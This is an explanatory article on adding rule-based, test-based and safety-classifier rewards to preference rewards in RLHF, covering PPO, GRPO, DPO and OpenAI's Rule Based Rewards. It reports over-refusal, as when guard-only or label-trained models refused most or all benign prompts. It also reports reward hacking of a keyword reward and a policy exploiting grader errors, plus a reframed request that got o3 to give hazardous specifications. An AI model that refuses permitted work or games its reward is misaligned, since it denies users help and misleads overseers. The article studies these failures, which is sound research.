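# Using Rule-Based and Tool-Execution Rewards Alongside Preference Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

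## How preference training works and where another score can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers show people several answers to the same prompt, record which one they choose, and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model's score for an answer is the *preference reward*, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

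Programs can score answers too. A test suite can check whether code works, a short Python script can count words or try to parse a reply as JSON, and a classifier can estimate how toxic a sentence is. A developer can add such a score to the training signal, alongside people's choices, as an *auxiliary reward*. How easily that works depends on the algorithm. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and its variant Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are online methods, which sample fresh answers from the model as it trains and score each one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in its usual form, is offline and learns from a fixed file of answers. Auxiliary rewards can work with DPO as well as PPO, contrary to what people often conclude, but the mechanics differ.

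An early experiment gives some reason to use both kinds of score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used 60,000 human comparisons to train a version of GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. On news, the trained model copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, yet labellers chose its summaries over human-written ones for 84% of the articles. The team suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy, in which case the reward model had learned to favour copying along with the qualities labellers wanted. But human comparisons worked better than an automatic score on another task, which was to continue a story in a "positive and happy" way. Labellers preferred text from a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons over text from one trained on a sentiment classifier's output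 in 77% of cases.

### Demonstrations, pairs and the reward model

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. In that stage, developers collect prompts with good answers, called demonstrations, and raise the probability the model gives to each answer, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model, viewed as a distribution over responses, is called the *policy*, and the loss is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ averaged over the demonstrations. This loss doesn't measure how much worse a different answer would have been. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that models trained on demonstrations alone tend to perform worse than models that also go through preference training, and that demonstrations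 usually cost more to collect than preference data.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment; the preferred response drafts a polite apology and the rejected one advises saying "you were busy". Developers ask for comparisons because people struggled to give consistent absolute scores in early trials. Ziegler and colleagues, who ran those trials, asked labellers to pick the best of four responses instead, though most later work uses pairs.

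The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a fixed worth $r(x,y)$, that a rater perceives this worth plus some random noise, and that the rater picks whichever looks better. With a particular noise distribution (the Gumbel) the probability of a choice becomes

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

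The reward model is a neural network that outputs $r$, and developers train it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the stored pairs.

The units of $r$ matter when a developer adds another score to it. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and adding 100 to every score for a prompt changes nothing. The difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. A difference of 0.5 corresponds to about 62% of raters preferring that response, and a difference of 2 to about 88%. A test result coded as +1 or -1 has no such interpretation until the developer decides how many log-odds a pass should count for. Many developers also rescale the reward model's output, so differences can no longer be read directly as log-odds. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, shifted and scaled theirs to mean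 0 and variance 1.

Preference labels are noisy. Members of Ziegler's team agreed with one another about 60% of the time on four-way comparisons of sentiment and Reddit summaries, where guessing would produce 25% agreement. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on the summaries.

### The KL penalty

Training against the reward model alone does not go well. The reward model learned from ordinary text, and a policy free to write anything can wander into text on which the scores mean little. So Ziegler and colleagues trained on a modified reward,

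$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name *KL penalty*. Ziegler and colleagues gave it several jobs. It keeps the policy varied and near the text on which the reward model is valid, and in the story task it also did part of the work of defining a good answer: labellers judged style, and the penalty took care of coherence and staying on topic.

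This penalty comes from two models' token probabilities and contains no human judgement about the response, so RLHF for language models was adding a non-preference term to the preference reward by 2019. The same experiments also used what would now count as a rule-based reward. Story continuations without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 received a fixed score of -1, as did summaries without a line break between tokens 55 and 75.

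The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given drift from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) mostly used 0.05. At 0.05, one extra point of reward offsets the penalty for a log-ratio of 20, which means the response is nearly half a billion times as likely as it was under the reference model. Spread over 200 tokens, that is roughly a 10% increase in probability per token.

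There is also an exact formula for the policy that would maximise $R$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If $r$ is the sum of a preference reward and an auxiliary reward, the exponential splits into two factors, one for each reward. The ideal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by both. Adding the auxiliary reward without changing $\beta$ also increases how much reward the policy can gain by moving away from the reference model. Real training may stop well short of this ideal. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the ideal policy for a small model and found that the trained policy still had a significant gap to it after two million sampled responses.

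### Why the reward needs no derivative

Neural network training normally involves computing a loss, using the chain rule to find how a small change in each weight would change it, and adjusting the weights accordingly. Compiling and testing a sampled program gives no useful gradient for this. A tiny change to one weight usually leaves the program identical, so the test result stays the same, while a larger change can switch the result abruptly from fail to pass.

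The way round this is to differentiate the probability of the response and leave the score alone. The expected reward is a sum over all possible responses, each weighted by its probability. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's weights, and use the fact that $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \,\big].$$

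This is the policy-gradient identity. The last expression is an average over responses that the policy itself produces, so the trainer can estimate it by sampling responses. For each sample, the trainer multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability, computed from the language model, by a number $r$. *DiCE* (2018) states that the estimator applies when the gradients of the scored function are "unavailable or nonexistent", so $r$ can come from any source, such as a compiler's exit code, a classifier's output or a word count. The reward model is a neural network and has derivatives, but this method does not use them either.

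Researchers used the trick to train text generators on computed scores well before they trained them on preferences. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) built on REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm based on the identity, to train directly on BLEU and ROUGE, which score a text by its overlap with a reference text. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) explicitly gave the reason for this approach, which is that such metrics are not differentiable. Ziegler and colleagues later presented preference learning as a remedy for tasks where programmatic rewards are poor proxies for what developers want.

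The KL penalty depends on the weights through $\pi_\theta$, so differentiating it directly produces an extra term, $-\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$. This term is zero because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are. The trainer can therefore treat the penalty as another number in the reward, without differentiating it. For the same reason, it can subtract any fixed amount $b(x)$ from the reward for a prompt without biasing the gradient, and PPO and GRPO both rely on this.

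The same freedom allows a developer to drop the preference reward entirely. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verification function replaces the reward model and the rest of the objective can stay the same. The function might return 1 when the final answer matches a known one and 0 otherwise, or it might run unit tests. Models trained this way on mathematics did poorly as chat assistants. The paper's own models, trained with a preference reward, scored 10 to 25 points higher on average across chat and creative-writing benchmarks. The models also differed in other ways, including their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, but it suggests why a developer might hesitate to rely on a verifier alone.

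### One step of PPO

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO trains a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token.

**Sample.** The trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the current policy writes a response, called a *rollout*, to each. The trainer records the probability the policy gave each token when generating it.

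**Score.** The reward model assigns a preference reward to each finished response, and the reference model supplies the token probabilities for the KL penalty. Any other scorers also run at this stage on the same text, and the trainer combines their outputs with the preference reward. The rest of the training step works the same way regardless of the number of scorers.

**Estimate the advantage.** A raw reward of 0.9 is hard to interpret. It is good news on a difficult prompt and bad news on an easy one. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value model, to predict from a partly written response how much reward is still to come. Call its prediction $V(s_t)$. At each token the trainer computes the surprise

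$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and adds up the later surprises with shrinking weights,

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The result is the *advantage*, an estimate of how much higher the reward from that token on was than expected. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) uses a typical setting of $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The value model predicts the total reward, so if a developer adds a test score, the value model must learn to predict that too. Many implementations then standardise the advantages across the batch, as the sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

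**Make a clipped update.** The trainer raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers it for the others, but only so far. Let $q_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)$ be the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability at sampling time. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(q_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(q_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big),$$

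with $\epsilon$ often at 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage. The objective rewards pushing it up to 0.12, and beyond that the curve is flat. If the token's probability has instead slipped below 0.10 because of changes elsewhere in the network, the minimum leaves the full gradient in place, so the update can still correct it. The trainer passes over the same batch several times (Ziegler and colleagues made four passes), then discards it and samples again from the updated policy.

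In the original tests of clipping, Schulman and colleagues scored performance on seven simulated robot tasks, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the best result. The average was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and -0.39 with no limit on the update. It is less clear whether language models need such cautious updates. Zeng and colleagues relay an argument that gradient estimates in language-model training are not noisy enough to justify that caution.

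Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty in place of clipping, and it did somewhat worse, scoring 0.74 in its best setting. That penalty measures distance from the policy just before the update, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF measures distance from a fixed reference model. Clipping restrains each update, but many small updates in the same direction can still move the policy a long way, so RLHF with PPO generally uses both clipping and the reference-model penalty.

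### GRPO's group mean in place of a value model

The value model is expensive. It is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It is also hard to train when the only reward arrives at the last token, a difficulty that *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) singles out. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model, does without one. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the trainer compares each with its siblings:

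$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s_r$ is their standard deviation. Every token of response $i$ gets the same $A_i$, and a PPO-style clipped update follows.

Suppose a pass-or-fail verifier gives a score of 1 to two of eight responses and 0 to the rest. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure -0.58. If only one response passes, its advantage rises to +2.65, so a success gets more weight when successes are rarer. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference from the mean is zero and the prompt contributes only the KL term. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, has a chapter on this "advantage collapse" under binary rewards.

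PPO for language models usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas the standard form of GRPO puts it directly into the loss (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). In GRPO, the penalty therefore does not affect the group's mean and standard deviation. Some developers omit it, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to use tools for mathematics. The rewards $r_i$ can come from a reward model or a verifier. Bhaskar and colleagues used a preference reward model with both PPO and GRPO and got their best results with GRPO.

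### Where in the response a score lands

It is possible to treat the whole response as one action with one reward. PPO in practice works token by token, so each number needs an address. The usual arrangement, in the form given in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, is

$$r_t = R(x,y)\cdot \mathbb{1}[y_t = \text{end token}] - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

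The last token of a response receives the reward for the whole response, and every token, including the last, receives a KL penalty. *Back to Basics* (2024) and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) both describe this arrangement. A test result can be added at the same place as the preference reward, since a program has to be complete before it can be run. PPO then uses the value model to estimate which tokens contributed to the result. GRPO doesn't distinguish between tokens this way, so a correct import statement in a failed program receives the same negative advantage as the bug three lines below it.

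The placement of the KL penalty can also affect response length. The expected penalty at each token is never negative, so longer responses tend to accumulate more of it, which mildly discourages length. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* treats this as an obstacle to learning long chains of reasoning and adds a separate reward to offset it, though training without that reward also worked in some settings.

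A response cut off by the length limit has no end token. The reward model learned to score text only at that token, so its output for such a response is undefined. The usual fix is to assign a constant reward of -1, which *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) calls the "EOS trick" (for "end of sequence"). The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used about -10. Both are rule-based rewards that replace the preference reward when the end token is missing, much like Ziegler's rule about full stops. Such a rule has long been a routine part of RLHF code.

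When a model uses tools, a rollout alternates between the model's text and tool results, so a score can also enter at the end of each turn. PPO's equations allow this, for instance as a small bonus when a tool call parses correctly. The advantage at a token sums only rewards from that token onwards, so the bonus would credit the call and the reasoning before it but not later turns. Plain GRPO doesn't support per-turn rewards. A developer can add the per-turn scores into $r_i$, but the sum is applied to every token, which loses the information about which turn earned each score. The simplest choice is a single score for the whole rollout. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* does this, using a rule-based verifier to score each trajectory.

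### Two responses and two scores

Suppose a user asks for a function that parses dates, and the policy writes two responses. Response A explains its code clearly but fails the tests, while response B is terse but passes. The reward model scores A at 1.4 and B at 0.9, and the test harness gives A -1 and B +1. For simplicity, a response's advantage here is its reward minus the mean of the two rewards, and the KL penalty is left out.

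| Response | Preference reward | Test reward | Sum | Advantage, preference only | Advantage, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | -1 | 0.4 | +0.25 | -0.75 |
| B | 0.9 | +1 | 1.9 | -0.25 | +0.75 |

The update makes the broken program more likely when the trainer uses only the preference reward. Adding the test reward reverses the update, making the broken program less likely, and triples its size. The update rule and the gradients stay the same, but the trainer multiplies the gradients by different numbers.

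The reversal depends on the weight. If the trainer multiplies the test reward by $w$ before adding it, A's total is $1.4 - w$ and B's is $0.9 + w$, and they meet at $w = 0.25$. At $w = 0.2$ the advantages are +0.05 and -0.05, so training still moves towards the broken program, only more slowly. GRPO removes even that consolation in a group of two. Dividing by the standard deviation turns any unequal pair into +1 and -1, so a test reward with $w = 0.2$ has no effect on the update at all, and one with $w = 0.3$ flips it completely. Larger groups behave more gradually. (Developers can also normalise each reward separately before adding them, which has consequences of its own.)

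Setting $w = 1$ also implies a value judgment, intended or not, by making a pass worth two points more than a failure. If the reward model's scores can still be interpreted as log-odds, failing code earns a higher total reward than passing code only when the model predicts that more than about 88% of raters would prefer it. That threshold may well be too low for a coding assistant.

### The DPO loss

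DPO reaches for the same goal by another route. The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty also runs backwards, expressing the reward through the policy's own probabilities, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) substitutes that expression into the Bradley-Terry model. A term that nobody can compute cancels, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

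The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with log-ratios in place of scores. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert implements it in four lines of code, with no separate reward model or sampling loop. The loss is averaged over stored pairs of responses, each with a label marking which response is preferred. A test result can affect training only if developers used it to build the dataset or the loss.

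## Toxicity classifiers and written safety rules

The simplest safety reward comes from a classifier that already exists. Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, takes a piece of text and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that a reader would find the text toxic. The open model toxic-bert returns similar numbers and runs on a developer's own hardware. Write $c(y)$ for the number a classifier gives to response $y$. The trainer subtracts a multiple of it from the preference reward:

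$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - w\,c(y).$$

With $w = 4$, lowering the probability of toxicity from 0.9 to 0.1 adds 3.2 points to the reward, while lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 adds less than 0.04, so the incentive becomes small once the text looks clean. If the developer used the classifier's log-odds instead of its probability, the step from 0.01 to 0.001 would be worth more than half as much as the step from 0.9 to 0.1, and the reward would keep favoring differences that no reader would notice.

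The formula uses $c(y)$ rather than $c(x,y)$, so the classifier scores the response without taking the request into account. It may not penalise polite, well-organised instructions for building a bomb, because they contain no insults. It can also penalise acceptable responses that quote offensive language. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample policy that allows a chatbot to classify, translate and summarise hateful material. One of its examples is a dictionary note about the first recorded American use of a slur, which a toxicity penalty would tend to count against the model. Toxicity classifiers have also often scored African American English as more toxic than comparable text in standard English, partly because their training labels had the same bias. Using such a score as a reward would push the model away from the dialect even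 when the user writes in it.

Guard models, which are safety classifiers that can read the prompt along with the response, avoid some of these errors, but they still need a boundary between safe and unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with a "Controversial" label between the two. When the Qwen team counted controversial prompts as unsafe, a 4-billion-parameter version reached an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 90.9 on one benchmark and 66.2 on another. When they counted those prompts as safe, the scores were 75.3 and 80.9. The benchmarks' makers had followed different labelling policies. A developer who uses a guard model as a reward trains on one such policy, perhaps without having chosen it.

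Keyword matching is even cruder. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes training a model to label content and explain the label, with a reward for explanations that agree with their labels. A keyword-matching version of the reward rose close to its maximum of 1.0 within six training steps, even though the explanations did not really agree with the labels. Scores from a language model judge were lower and more informative.

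### The policy that refuses everything

Even with a perfect safety classifier, a policy rewarded only for safety can get the highest reward by refusing every prompt, because "I can't help with that" is never toxic.

The Qwen team tested this on Qwen3-4B. Their guard-only reward was 1 if the guard model labelled both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Their hybrid reward started from a preference model's score for helpfulness, then capped the score at -10 for an unsafe response and at -5 for a refusal. The table gives the results, in percent, with reasoning switched off. The training reward did not use WildGuard or Qwen3-235B. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of general answer quality.

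| Training | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Guard-only reward | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the guard-only model must have refused at least 64% of the benign prompts, even if it refused every harmful one. The training data made this over-refusal worse because it contained only harmful prompts, so the model never saw a case where refusing was a mistake. The hybrid reward penalised refusals even on harmful prompts, which pushed the model to answer them harmlessly instead. Its measured success depends on the judge, since WildGuard classified 98.1% of the hybrid model's responses as safe and Qwen3-235B only 86.5%.

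In a similar experiment in *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), larger models trained on guard feedback alone improved, at least according to a language-model judge, while a small model ended up refusing nearly everything. The paper attributes the difference to the small model's limited capacity. That could be a reason to try guard feedback alone first when training a large model, though the Qwen result shows that this can fail badly.

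### Sparrow's rules and the trouble with human safety labels

DeepMind trained Sparrow, a dialogue agent for answering factual questions, using 23 written rules instead of one broad idea of harm. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, asked raters to try to make the agent break a particular rule and then judge whether it had. The team used these judgements, from more than 14,000 conversations, to train a second reward model that takes a rule as part of its input and estimates whether the agent violated it. They then used the rule model and the preference models together in reinforcement learning. Raters who tried to provoke a violation succeeded 8% of the time. The agent could still show distributional biases, which are differences in how it treats social groups that appear only across many answers. A rule model that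 checks one conversation at a time is poorly suited to detecting them.

Sparrow's rules reached the policy through human labels, and Mu and colleagues at OpenAI had trouble with such labels. They gave detailed instructions to experienced annotators, who rated four responses to each safety-related prompt from 1 to 7. The first model trained on these ratings refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts in the data had a refusal among the badly rated responses, so the reward model had seen three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The safety data had this effect even though it made up only about 1% of the reward model's training set. To fix the problem, the team replaced one response to each safe prompt with a stock refusal from a list of about 50. In another experiment, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which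 is no use to someone in another country.

### Propositions, a grader and a linear score

Mu and colleagues left out the labelling step and put the rules directly into the reward, a method they call Rule Based Rewards.

It begins with a policy that assigns each kind of request a type of response. Requests for criminal advice, hateful content or illegal sexual content get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Messages about wanting to self-harm get a soft refusal, which declines to give methods but acknowledges how the user feels. Other requests, including borderline ones such as classifying a hateful post, get a full answer. An automated system labels each training prompt with a response type. People agreed with 85% of its "comply" labels and 90% of its "hard refusal" labels, so some prompts received the wrong rules.

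Mu and colleagues then broke the policy's requirements for a response into 21 *propositions*, which are true-or-false statements about the response, such as "contains a short apology", "uses judgmental language" and "contains disallowed content". They chose this form because language models were more accurate at answering narrow yes-or-no questions than at rating a response against a long policy.

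A fixed language model, the grader, checks each proposition. Its prompt contains the relevant parts of the policy, some worked examples, and an instruction to output only "yes" or "no". The trainer converts the probabilities of those two tokens into an estimated probability that the proposition is true, which becomes a feature $\phi_i$. A clearly true proposition might get 0.98 and a doubtful one 0.55. The grader had no safety training because a model trained only to be helpful labeled disallowed content more precisely.

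Five more features describe the response as a whole, in classes that run from "ideal" to "disallowed". The trainer multiplies the probabilities of the propositions that belong to each class and rescales the products to sum to 1. Without these features, a linear function couldn't express a requirement such as "apologises and declines and doesn't lecture", which fails if any part fails. The method uses 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for full answers, including these five.

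The total reward is a weighted sum of the features added to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Finding the weights takes ranked examples, and the policy makes these easy to produce. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, the team had a model write one perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a lecture or a non sequitur, and one response with the forbidden content. The rules fix the order, so nobody has to rank anything. The team then chose the weights that minimise a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs in which $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$:

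$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big).$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough for an accurate fit. The only human labels covered 518 responses, and the team used these labels to refine the grader's prompts.

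### A ranking with invented numbers

This example uses made-up numbers to compare three responses to a request for malware on three features. The helpful-only reward model gives the highest score to the response that provides the malware.

| Response | Helpful-only score | Declines | Judgmental | Disallowed | Rule score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brief refusal | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | +0.70 | 0.90 |
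| B: refusal with a lecture | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | -0.90 | -0.30 |
| C: working malware | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | -3.25 | -1.45 |

The target order is A, B, C. With all weights at zero, the total equals the helpful-only score and the order is reversed. The hinge loss is 1.4 for A over B, 2.2 for B over C and 2.6 for A over C. Weights of +1 for declining, -2 for judgmental language and -3 for disallowed content give totals of 0.9, -0.3 and -1.0. That is the right order, but B leads C by only 0.7, so that pair has a loss of 0.3. Changing the disallowed-content weight to -3.5 gives the totals in the table. Every lead is then at least one point, so the loss is zero.

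A weight of -35 on disallowed content would also give zero loss here, but weight decay pulls the fitted weights towards zero. The rule score therefore ends up about as large as it needs to be to correct this particular reward model, and differences in helpfulness still count among responses that obey the rules. A different reward model would need a new fit. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the class weights by hand, from +1 for ideal to -1 for disallowed, and then ten times those values. Both versions led to more refusals of safe prompts than the fitted weights did. The larger weights matched the safety of the model trained on human labels and led to fewer refusals than that model.

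### How the trained models behaved

The main experiment compared three models comparable in size to GPT-4, all trained with PPO. One used only helpfulness data, one added the repaired human safety labels, and one added the rules. For the human evaluation, members of the research team judged responses to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They labeled 283 of the prompts as deserving an answer and 70 as deserving a refusal. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages before it.

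| Training | Free of disallowed content | Safe prompts answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules plus reward model | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human labels was the safest, but it also refused the most harmless requests, such as one to explain how to steal a base in baseball. The model trained with written rules was slightly less safe but answered nearly all the harmless requests that the first model refused.

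The lead of the rules over helpful-only training is less certain, because a difference of 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, could be chance. But the measure also makes the helpful-only model look safer than it is. The first column appears to cover all 353 responses (the reported standard errors fit that reading), and most of the prompts gave the models little reason to write anything disallowed. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chat logs, the helpful-only model avoided disallowed content 69% of the time and the model trained with rules 96%. Those figures come from the method's own propositions, but Llama Guard 2, an outside classifier, also scored the model trained with rules higher, at 95% compared with 86%.

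The same caution applies to the team's internal automated test. It gave F1 scores of 94.4 for the rules, 92.1 for helpful-only training and 91.1 for human labels, but it scored responses using the same propositions that had supplied the training reward. The test used new prompts and did not use the fitted weights. Still, if the grader misclassifies some kind of response, the policy can learn to exploit the error, and the test will make the same error. Mu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which is why they also ran the human evaluation.

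The choice of grader matters a lot. Across four model sizes, from smallest to largest, average accuracy on the propositions was 43.8%, 68.0%, 74.8% and 93.6%, so the smallest did worse than guessing. Policies trained with larger graders made fewer needless refusals, while safety stayed roughly level. Even the largest grader was right only 83% of the time about whether a response fully answered the request.

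The preference reward also helped on safety prompts, where refusals of safe prompts rose slightly when the team used the rules alone. The small size of this change suggests that most of the reward's effect on those prompts came from the rules. Rules could also compensate for a bad reward model. Adding them to the one trained on human safety labels cut needless refusals by about 16 percentage points. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

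According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used rule-based rewards in its safety training since the launch of GPT-4. OpenAI recommends them for behaviour that clear rules can describe, and leaves qualities such as an essay's coherence to human feedback.

### Rules extracted from preferences

Writing propositions by hand takes expertise and requires knowing in advance what matters. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, instead derived rules from preference data, for general chat rather than safety. They gave 256 pairs of responses, with the preferred one marked, to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to justify each choice. The model then extracted rules from its chains of reasoning and merged the duplicates, which left 1-2% of the original list. One of the remaining rules is that the assistant should seek clarification when a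 request is ambiguous. During training, a small language model scores each response 0 or 1 on each rule. The average of these scores is the rule-based reward, which the trainer adds to the preference reward.

Wang and Xiong multiplied the average by 10 and subtracted 7.5 before adding it to the preference score. The subtraction has no effect in GRPO, which removes the group's mean. The multiplication matters a great deal because they sampled only two responses per prompt. In a group of two, as in the date-parsing example, an added reward has an effect only if it changes which response scores higher. An unscaled average can reverse only pairs whose preference scores lie within a point of each other.

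After a correction for answer length, the resulting model scored 21.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's. The best baseline without rules scored 16.8%. But the researchers also told the verifier to count a rule as satisfied only if the response was concise. Two reduced versions of the method, which tested the scaling and the concision requirement, scored 14.5% and 16.5%, both below the baseline. The extracted rules alone may therefore account for little of the gain. On the dataset that supplied the rules, the score rose only from 76.1% to 77.2%.

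Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, extracted over 1,000 yes-or-no principles, such as clarity or the accuracy of information, from human reviewers' written comments. They trained a reward model that takes a principle as input, as Sparrow's rule model does.

### Grading the answer against a specification

Mu and colleagues' method first decides from the prompt whether the model should refuse, so a rephrased prompt can change everything. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example from OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse. It supplied full electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering problem, and refused when a blunter request asked for the same figures. Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges what the response gives away. One reward model scores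 safety $s$ from 0 to 1 against a written specification for that category of content, with partial credit for minor violations. Another scores helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

$$R = h \cdot s.$$

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. In an example with invented values, a detailed answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$ receives a reward of 0, a curt refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ receives 0.1, and a refusal that points to something useful might receive 0.5. The model can therefore no longer get a high reward by refusing everything.

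Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Unlike the judges in Mu's study, the human reviewers who compared them on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour did not see the company's policy. The reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In automated grading, the safety gain was clearest on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear. The new model had slightly more violations on openly malicious requests for illicit help, though the team thinks these violations were mostly minor.

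Researchers outside OpenAI have since combined these components in other ways. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) follows the style of Mu and colleagues but takes its scores from a guard model. On a sensitive prompt, a safe response receives 0.5 and a response that answers the prompt receives another 1.0, so a refusal misses most of the reward.

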